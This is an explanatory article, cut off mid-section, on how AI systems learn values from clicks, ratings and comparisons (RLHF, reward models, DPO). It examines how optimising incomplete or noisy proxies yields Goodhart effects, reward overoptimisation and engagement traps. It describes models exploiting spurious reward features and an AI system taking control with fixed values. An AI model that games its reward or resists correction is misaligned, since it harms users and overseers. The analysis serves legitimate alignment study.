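# How AI systems learn human values from simplified signals, and what the learned values miss

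## From human signals to a learned value function

Value learning means inferring what people value from evidence about them, so that an AI system can act on those values without a hand-written rule. The evidence is usually simple, such as a click, a star rating or a choice between two answers. A training procedure uses many of these signals to produce a function that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the system then looks for outcomes with high numbers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), companies train chatbots on people's comparisons of the chatbots' answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude and Bard among the models trained this way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) still calls RLHF the canonical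 approach, although several variants now compete with it.

A small example supplies most of the vocabulary. A cyclist uses a route planner to get to work. The app shows her two routes and she taps one. The tap is a signal: an observable act that the app's makers take as evidence of what she values. The routes differ in their attributes, the features of an outcome that she cares about, which here are minutes of riding and the number of busy junctions. A value function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Economists call it a utility function, and engineers who use it in training call it a reward function. Suppose hers is

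value = −(minutes) − 4 × (busy junctions)

A 26-minute route with one busy junction scores −30, so it ranks above a 20-minute route with three busy junctions, which scores −32. The 4 in the formula sets the trade-off rate, which is how much of one attribute offsets one unit of another. Here, avoiding one busy junction offsets four extra minutes of travel.

The app's makers cannot look up her values in this form, and her values may not have such a form. Instead, they have a proxy, a measurable quantity or learned function that stands in for what she values. Journey time alone would be a crude proxy and would send her down the 20-minute route. A function fitted to a year of her taps would probably do better, though it would still be a proxy.

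### Why learn values instead of writing them down

Programmers can write a value function by hand when success is easy to define, as in chess, where the rules determine who has won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often yields behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Concepts like happiness are even harder to define. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that philosophers do not agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract words, let alone in terms that a computer can execute. Petersen proposes the usual solution in computing for a task too complex to program, which is to build a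 machine that learns it.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) is an early formal statement of this idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Dewey objected that such an agent's goal is the reward, which does not match human goals, so a very capable agent would often act against what people want. He instead proposed "value learners", agents that learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the start, provided that their designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

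GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Value Learning* quotes a description of the mechanism. The agent starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, revises the probabilities as evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the highest expected value across the pool. Suppose the route planner assigns 80% to the function above and 20% to the possibility that the cyclist cares only about minutes. The short route then has an expected value of 0.8 × (−32) + 0.2 × (−20) = −29.6, and the quieter route 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−26) = −29.2, so the planner recommends the quieter one. If the 80% fell below 75%, it would recommend the short route instead. These values can be combined only because both functions are measured in minutes; functions in unrelated units would first need a common scale.

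Part of this scheme has to stay fixed. In Bostrom's version, as Petersen describes it, a "value criterion" determines how well each candidate function fits. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The agent can learn a great deal about what the envelope probably contains, but its goal never changes. Designers of a value learner therefore still write a rule of evidence by hand, instead of the values themselves.

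*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) describes the most demanding version of the project. Ambitious value learning seeks to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour. The function must be good enough that a system more capable than people could maximise it without limit and make the world better for them than they could themselves. Imitation can at best match human performance. Shah treated this as a problem of definition and assumed unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place people in simulated worlds with false memories and record what they do. These assumptions remove several practical problems, including situations unlike any in the training data and systems that act before their estimate of the utility function has settled.

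A commenter under Shah's post objected that even when values are learned from data, someone must still specify which physical thing is "the human", what to do when that human is inconsistent, and how to interpret actions that fit many different goals. The commenter added that a mistake in any of these would do the same harm as a mistake in a hand-written value function. Shah agreed with most of this and thought ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong target, but he defended the assumption that there is a function to find. He argued that if one can rank all possible sequences of actions from best to worst, then some utility function makes the top one optimal, however contradictory people's daily choices may be. Another commenter replied that "best" presupposes a standard of correct judgement that nobody knows how to spell out. Shah's defence seems right, but it establishes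 only that a suitable function exists and gives no method for learning it from behaviour.

### From comparisons to scores

Working systems are less ambitious, and most follow a pattern that Christiano and colleagues established. They wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on tasks that people can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate or define, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and marked the clip they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. In some domains people found comparing easier than giving absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

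The contractors could also mark the clips as equally good, in which case the training procedure counted half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers dropped these incomparable pairs from the data, so the reward function could not learn anything that a refusal to compare might reveal about someone's values.

To turn choices into numbers, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which is still the standard assumption in this kind of training. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on playing strengths and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment of 1952. Each option has a score s, and the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

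P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how often the higher-rated player will win. Turning the formula round gives the score difference from the observed choices. If people choose A over B with probability p, then

s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

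If people choose A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, about 1.10. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is ln 9, about 2.20. An even split gives a difference of zero.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. A score of 5 therefore has meaning only relative to another option's score, and doesn't show whether the option is good or bad. Multiplying every score by a constant does change the predictions. Doubling the scores, for example, turns a predicted 75% into 90%, because ln 9 is twice ln 3.

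The size of a gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose one option over the other. If nearly everyone prefers the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is large. If people split 55 to 45 over two pieces of medical advice, the gap is only 0.2, even though the choice may matter far more. Reading the scores as amounts of value assumes that people pick the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. That is often plausible, but the comparisons themselves don't establish it.

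The model also predicts choices for pairs that nobody has compared. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the two gaps of ln 3 add up to ln 9, and the model predicts that they will choose A over C 90% of the time. Much of its appeal is that it needs few numbers. Ten options form 45 pairs, and the model covers them all with nine free numbers. The tradeoff, as Fang and colleagues explain, is that it cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

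### Training a model on the scores

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their procedure became the template for chatbots. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

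On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Training adjusts the network so as to lower the following quantity, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

where P is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model scores the chosen answer higher by ln 3, the loss for that pair is −ln 0.75, about 0.29. If it has the same gap the wrong way round, the loss is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. When people split 75 to 25 on a pair, a gap of exactly ln 3 gives the lowest average loss, which is how the proportions in the data end up as distances between scores.

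In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges these answers during training. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the language model's answers drift from those of the starting model. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stood for gets worse.

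The method worked very well by the measure its makers chose, which was contractors' preferences. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. A reward model trained on some contractors' choices predicted those of a separate group with about 70% accuracy. Contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, so there was little more agreement for the reward model to capture.

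Ouyang and colleagues described their target as the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not human values in any broader sense. Some of the trade-offs also came from the instructions the contractors received. Where helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, the researchers asked them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on labels from the same contractors under the evaluation instructions would presumably have learned to weigh these goals differently.

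Some later methods drop the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Raheja and Pochhi explain. If a language model perfectly maximises reward minus the drift penalty, the probability it gives to each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward / β) and rescaled so that the total is 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. Rearranging this formula gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, up to a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, so developers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. The model's probabilities still imply a value function, and the method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

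### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses what people already do, without asking them to compare options. It searches for a reward function under which their recorded behaviour would make sense. Suppose the route planner logs the cyclist's rides. If she regularly rides six extra minutes to avoid two busy junctions, avoiding each junction is worth at least three minutes to her. If she never rides ten extra minutes to avoid two, it is worth at most five. Both bounds assume that she knew the alternatives and chose well among them. Casper and colleagues trace both this approach and RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their choices. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also treats learning from comparisons and inverse reinforcement learning as searches for the same hidden reward function,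 using different evidence. In practice, though, inverse reinforcement learning needs people who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because nobody can easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one.

### Where errors can enter

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and training the system on it. The same division into signal, inference and optimisation fits the route planner. The signal can mislead if the cyclist taps the longer route because of roadworks that morning and the app records only the tap. The inference can go wrong even when the signals are accurate, since many value functions fit the same choices, and a planner with no data on hills may attribute her dislike of a steep road to its junctions. Optimisation adds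 a further risk, because a planner that searches ten thousand routes for the highest score is more likely than one that compares two to find a route that scores well but is a poor choice, such as a towpath with no junctions and no lighting.

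## How an incomplete proxy produces absurd trade-offs

The unlit towpath scores well because the planner's formula includes junctions but not lighting. A value function can predict people's everyday choices very well and still produce results like this, for at least three reasons. It may apply a trade-off rate far outside the range where people would accept it, leave out an attribute, or contain errors that are small for ordinary options but large for a few unusual ones.

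### A trade-off rate that stays constant

The cyclist's formula counts each busy junction as four extra minutes, however long the ride is. It therefore ranks a 70-minute ride with no busy junctions (−70) above a 30-minute ride with eleven of them (−74). She may well accept four extra minutes to avoid one junction but refuse forty to avoid eleven, since she has to get to work.

A more formal example shows how bad the result can get. Suppose someone cares about two goods, and her true value function is

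value = ln x + ln y

where x and y are the amounts she has. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns: going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much value as going from 10 to 20. When she has 10 of each, a little more x is worth as much to her as a little more y, so she will trade small amounts one for one. If all the comparisons in the training data come from around that point, the function x + y fits them almost perfectly.

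Now an agent shops for her with a budget of 19. A unit of y costs 1 and a unit of x costs 0.9, so the budget covers exactly 10 of each. The proxy x + y counts a unit of either good as one point, and x is cheaper, so an agent that maximises the proxy spends the whole budget on x.

| x | y | Proxy (x + y) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.61 |
| 10.6 | 9.5 | 20.1 | 4.61 (the maximum) |
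| 15 | 5.5 | 20.5 | 4.41 |
| 20 | 1 | 21 | 3.00 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 0.74 |
| 21.1 | 0 | 21.1 | falls without limit as y nears 0 |

The best purchase improves on 10 of each by only 0.003, so she had almost nothing to gain from optimisation, yet the agent leaves her with no y. At 20 of x and 1 of y, she would give up about 0.05 units of y for another unit of x, but the agent gives up 0.9. The agent's purchase is also very sensitive to prices. If x cost 1.1 instead of 0.9, the agent would buy 19 of y and no x, whereas the best purchase would move only to about 8.6 of x and 9.5 of y.

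The true value function in the example is also numerical, so the example is not an argument against numerical value functions in general. With two goods, a few comparisons near 20 and 1 would reveal the change in her trade-off rate, and a flexible model could then learn the curve. This is much harder with dozens of attributes, because an optimiser tends to end up at extreme combinations, which people rarely face and the data therefore contain few judgements about.

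Developers face a related problem when they combine several goals, such as helpfulness and caution, into one score with fixed weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves that when two sets of weights favour different answers, a language model trained hard enough on one set does worse under the other than a system that finds out the weights before picking an answer. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, and answer B scores the reverse. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution, A beats B by 0.78 to 0.42, and heavy training makes the model give A nearly every time. A user with the opposite weights then gets an answer worth 0.42 to her, although the model could have produced B, worth 0.78 to her, before this training.

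### An omitted attribute has a price of zero

A formula that leaves out lighting gives it zero weight, so the planner will accept any loss of light for the smallest saving in minutes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. Resources are limited, so only some states are feasible, namely those with C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C rises with every attribute because increasing any of them uses up some of a shared resource. The person's true value U also rises with every attribute. The machine's proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

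Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose the machine has stopped while lighting, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, which the machine could use to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the machine had not finished. The argument works for any continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it counts, no matter how much people care about lighting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result need not be bad, because life at the floor may be tolerable.

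Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system, like those that rank posts by engagement. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Zero is a natural floor for each attribute, because a negative value also has a positive square and would use up resources. They imagine a start with high diversity and well-being, such as (1, 1, 7, 7). If the system raises revenue and engagement quality together and lowers the other two together, the totals change as follows.

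| State | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system passes through the best possible state and keeps going. Proxy and value rise together during the first half of the process, so the proxy would have looked like an excellent guide to anyone who checked it then. In the last step, the system gives up 2 units of diversity and well-being for a gain of 0.14 in the proxy. Using a different pair of attributes in the proxy wouldn't help, since every pair ends at 14.1.

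Still, the floor at zero keeps the loss small, from 16 to 14.1. Theorem 2 gives the exact condition for losses of any size. For any level of true value u, however low, there is a set of feasible states worth at least u. If this set is compact for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. A compact set has a limit in every direction and includes its own edges. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's looser wording, a big enough change to the world in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.

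The proof extends the earlier one. If the set of states worth at least u is compact, the proxy reaches its highest value within that set at some state. From there, the machine can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy then exceeds its highest value within the set, so a machine that keeps raising it must eventually leave the set for good. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a machine can push to its maximum while true value keeps returning to at least u.

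A small example shows a loss without limit. Take two attributes that always add up to zero, and let the true value of each be 1 − e^(−s). At (0, 0) the total is 0. The proxy counts only the first attribute, so the machine keeps shifting resources to it from the second:

| Shift | State | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | −1.1 |
| 3 | (3, −3) | −18 |
| 5 | (5, −5) | −146 |

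The first attribute can add at most 1 to the total, while the second can subtract any amount. Diminishing returns cause the damage. If true value were the sum of the two attributes, every state in the table would be worth 0 and the omission would do no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalise this in Proposition 1. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra value it yields per extra unit of resource, and they give three conditions that together guarantee compactness. First, sensitivity must never increase as an attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. Second, value and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Third, each further unit of an attribute must use at least some minimum amount of the resource. The two-attribute example meets all three conditions, with a sensitivity of e^(−s).

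Diminishing returns and scarce resources are common enough to make the theorem worrying. But it applies to a machine that pursues one fixed proxy to the end, and it doesn't establish how much optimisation people can allow before outcomes start to get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that harm is no longer guaranteed if people can replace the proxy or switch the machine off along the way.

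### When the proxy is right on average

Even a proxy that includes every attribute and weights them sensibly can overrate particular options. Choosing options with high scores then partly selects for these errors. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

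Gans proves that if the reward equals the true probability that an answer is acceptable, and the aim stays fixed, RLHF never lowers the expected value of the result, however strongly developers apply it. He then gives an example where the reward has errors. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, which could be a confident tone.

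| Answer | Share of the starting model's answers | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward is highest for C, the worst answer. It would still look good in a test on the starting model's answers, because C makes up only one in fifty of them and the reward's correlation with acceptability is about 0.88.

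By the formula in the previous section, RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β), so a weaker drift penalty β means harder optimisation. Gans calculates where the model starts and where it ends up as β approaches zero. The same formula gives the steps in between:

| β | A | B | C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
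| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from B to A, because the difference in reward between them is large. Once B has almost disappeared, further training mostly moves probability from A to C, because C's reward is slightly higher. Average acceptability peaks with moderate training and falls below its starting level only when β drops below about 0.008. Average reward rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't show when acceptability starts to fall.

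### Why the rare, large errors matter most

How far selection can safely go depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a simple equation:

proxy = goal + error

They keep only the options with the highest proxy scores, then shrink that top fraction and ask what happens to the goal among the options that remain. In most of their cases, the error is independent of the goal. The result depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has light tails because extreme values become rare extremely fast. A power law, where the frequency of a value x is proportional to, for example, 1/x⁵, has a heavy tail because very large values remain a real possibility.

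| Goal | Error | What stricter selection does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the proxy fades very slowly |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of unselected options |
| Power law | Power law, lighter tail than the goal's | The proxy becomes an almost perfect guide |
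| Power law | Power law, heavier tail than the goal's | The proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when further selection is useless, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful.

An error unrelated to the goal can still turn the correlation negative. Suppose the bar is a proxy score of 10, the goal ranges from 0 to 1, and errors follow the 1/x⁵ distribution. A good option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to clear the bar, and a bad one with a goal of 0 needs at least 10. Errors above a given level exceed it by a third of that level on average, so good options that clear the bar do so by an average of 3 points, and bad ones by 3.3. Among the options that clear it, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average. With exponential errors, the average excess is the same for both, which is why the goal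 levels off instead of falling.

For power-law errors and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. Even a correlation of 0.9 supports choosing only roughly the top half. A correlation of 0.99 supports the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. When the goal also has a power-law distribution, the harm can begin at a much smaller fraction.

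The harm in the bounded case is also limited. Excessive selection loses the gains and does about as well as picking at random. Results worse than random require errors that depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest error tails. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

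El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually change the user's taste. They tried 100,000 settings and scored each with a proxy that underestimated how much the user's taste would change. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the settings, but the setting with the highest proxy score achieved 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They call this suggestive but not compelling evidence about what happens in practice, which seems right because the simulation represents the user with a single number.

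Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If the error and the goal are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, stricter selection raises the goal without limit, even though its correlation with the proxy goes to zero. They call this benign Goodhart. For heavy-tailed errors, they give an example in which the goal falls towards its minimum, but they assume that large errors go with low values of the goal. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in that example. So a heavy tail is a warning sign, but how the error and the goal vary together also matters.

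It is hard to know which of these cases applies to a real reward model. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of tails in actual applications. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot find out in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can calculate the error. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI and conclude that developers should optimise such systems only up to a principled limit. They are right that nobody can calculate the turning point beforehand, but their choice of default is less well supported. The theorems cover particular distributions, and failing to rule out heavy tails does not show that they are present. Developers can also look for the turning point during training by asking people to judge new outputs, at least for tasks where people can tell good outputs from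 bad ones.

### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used those scores to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of the pairs. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

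They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and also the quantity behind the drift penalty in RLHF. With d as the square root of that divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

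best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy model and the method, and a larger b means an earlier and lower peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so at least part of the fit was a prediction.

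Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The drift penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

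In theory, if the proxy differed from the gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would always rise along with the proxy. In the experiment the gold score fell, so either the errors had some other distribution or the proxy had a different kind of fault. But the experiment cannot measure how far a proxy departs from human values, because the gold model is itself a network trained on people's comparisons.

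Those models are now several generations old. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a similar arrangement with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds a law that covers data and optimisation together. Performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. The law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. While K is the smaller of the two terms, more optimisation helps. Once ln M is the smaller, only more data helps, and the amount needed grows very fast. Leaving constants aside, each extra unit of K calls for about 2.7 times as many comparisons. This formula levels off and never falls, so it describes how much optimisation a set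 of comparisons can support, whereas the curves of 2022 also describe the damage beyond that point. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for reward models that write out their judgements as text, with the caution that the plots do not amount to a fitted law.

### How fragile is value?

There are good reasons to doubt that every slightly wrong proxy ends in disaster, and these results don't show that it does. The traditional argument for the danger is that human value is too complex to write down in full, and so fragile that a future lacking even one part of it could be worthless. The usual examples are hand-written descriptions that leave something out entirely, such as consciousness or people's dislike of repetition. A function learned from many examples would probably make milder mistakes. Someone who describes a face in words may forget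 to mention nostrils, but a network trained on photographs of faces will include them.

We can test this objection on the two examples from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Suppose the proxy gives the neglected attributes a fraction of their correct weight, instead of none, and the machine maximises the proxy completely.

| Weight on the neglected attributes, relative to the correct weight | Final value in the recommender example (start: 16) | Final value in the two-attribute example (start: 0) |
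|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 19.0 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.01 | 14.3 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 14.1 | falls without limit |

Halving a weight does little harm, even under unlimited optimisation. In the recommender example, any weight above a seventh of the correct one leaves people better off than at the start. In the shopping example, an agent that maximises 1.2 ln x + 0.8 ln y instead of ln x + ln y buys about 12.7 of x and 7.6 of y, which is as bad for her as losing 2% of the budget. The proxy still has diminishing returns, so the agent never gives up all of either good.

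So the objection is correct about proxies that include everything that matters, have roughly the right weights and keep the right shape at the extremes, but it is less convincing about errors on unusual options. A network that generates typical faces draws on what its training photographs had in common, whereas a system that searches all possible images for the one with the highest face score may find an image that nobody would recognise as a face. In Gans's example, the starting model gives the worst answer 2% of the time, and a system that fully maximises the reward gives it every time. Learning from examples therefore protects most when a system stays close to the kinds of outcome it learned from.

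The second part of the objection is that an imperfect value function is most dangerous if one system suddenly takes control of the world and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can alter them, restrict their roles or build better ones. The outcome then depends on whether these corrections keep pace with the systems' growing influence, which the theorems leave open. Companies and political processes already pursue aims that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure partly hold them in check. That comparison isn't entirely reassuring, since those checks often fail.

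Some of the assumptions behind the guarantee of harm are easy to accept. Attributes often compete for time, money or space, and most good things have diminishing returns. The remaining assumptions need checking case by case. If better lighting always came with fewer junctions, a planner that ignored lighting would still provide it. If the darkest available route were only slightly dim, ignoring lighting would do the cyclist little harm. If she could correct the planner after one bad ride, it would stop sending her down the towpath. The assumption that an attribute has almost no weight in the proxy is often realistic, because a function learned from taps can only reflect what influenced the taps. If all the routes she has compared were well lit, her choices contain no evidence that she cares about lighting.

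## What clicks, ratings and approval record

The meaning of a signal depends largely on when a person gives it. People click on a video before watching it, so a click mostly records the appeal of the title and thumbnail. Watch time records that they stayed, but not whether they were glad afterwards. A reply to a post may express interest or fury. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's advice usually comes after the person has read it but before they have followed it. Each signal leaves out whatever the person didn't know or wasn't thinking about at the time, and collecting more of the same signal doesn't recover it.

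### Clicks and watch time

Companies that rank posts and videos often treat time spent as a sign of satisfaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can mislead even a company that wants only to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or ate them absent-mindedly and hopes the host will take the bowl away.

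Their model divides each user into two selves. The reflective self plans ahead, decides whether to open the app, and has the preferences that count as the user's own. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to leave. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
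- W is the value of what she could do with the time instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

At first the reflective self is getting something out of the session. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W to her. Then she has had enough, but she keeps going until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Putting the two phases together gives

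session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second number is negative, she doesn't open the app at all. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the company makes its videos steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

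Someone watching only session length would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest session is always worth nothing to the user. The company could also have reached 15 items by making videos that hold her interest for longer, with p at 0 and q at 14/15. That session would be worth 7.5 to her, but someone who measured only session length could not tell it from the moreish one.

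A video that is hard to stop watching may also be a better video, so moreishness isn't always bad. If v rises by 0.4 for each unit of p in the example, the value of a session rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and engagement is a good guide to value over that range. The value then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions average 18.6 items.

In this model, whether a user comes back is better evidence than how long she stays, because her reflective self decides whether to return. The evidence is still coarse, because she opens the app whether the session is worth 5 to her or almost nothing. The model also defines which of her choices are mistakes, but in practice that is much harder to tell, since many people watch three hours of snooker and don't regret it.

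### What Twitter's ranking showed and what readers wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. Around that time, the ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

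In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The chronological list already reflects whom people chose to follow, so differences between the lists come from the ranking. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

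The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a common unit for how widely scores spread around their average.

| Measure | Ranked list compared with chronological list |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
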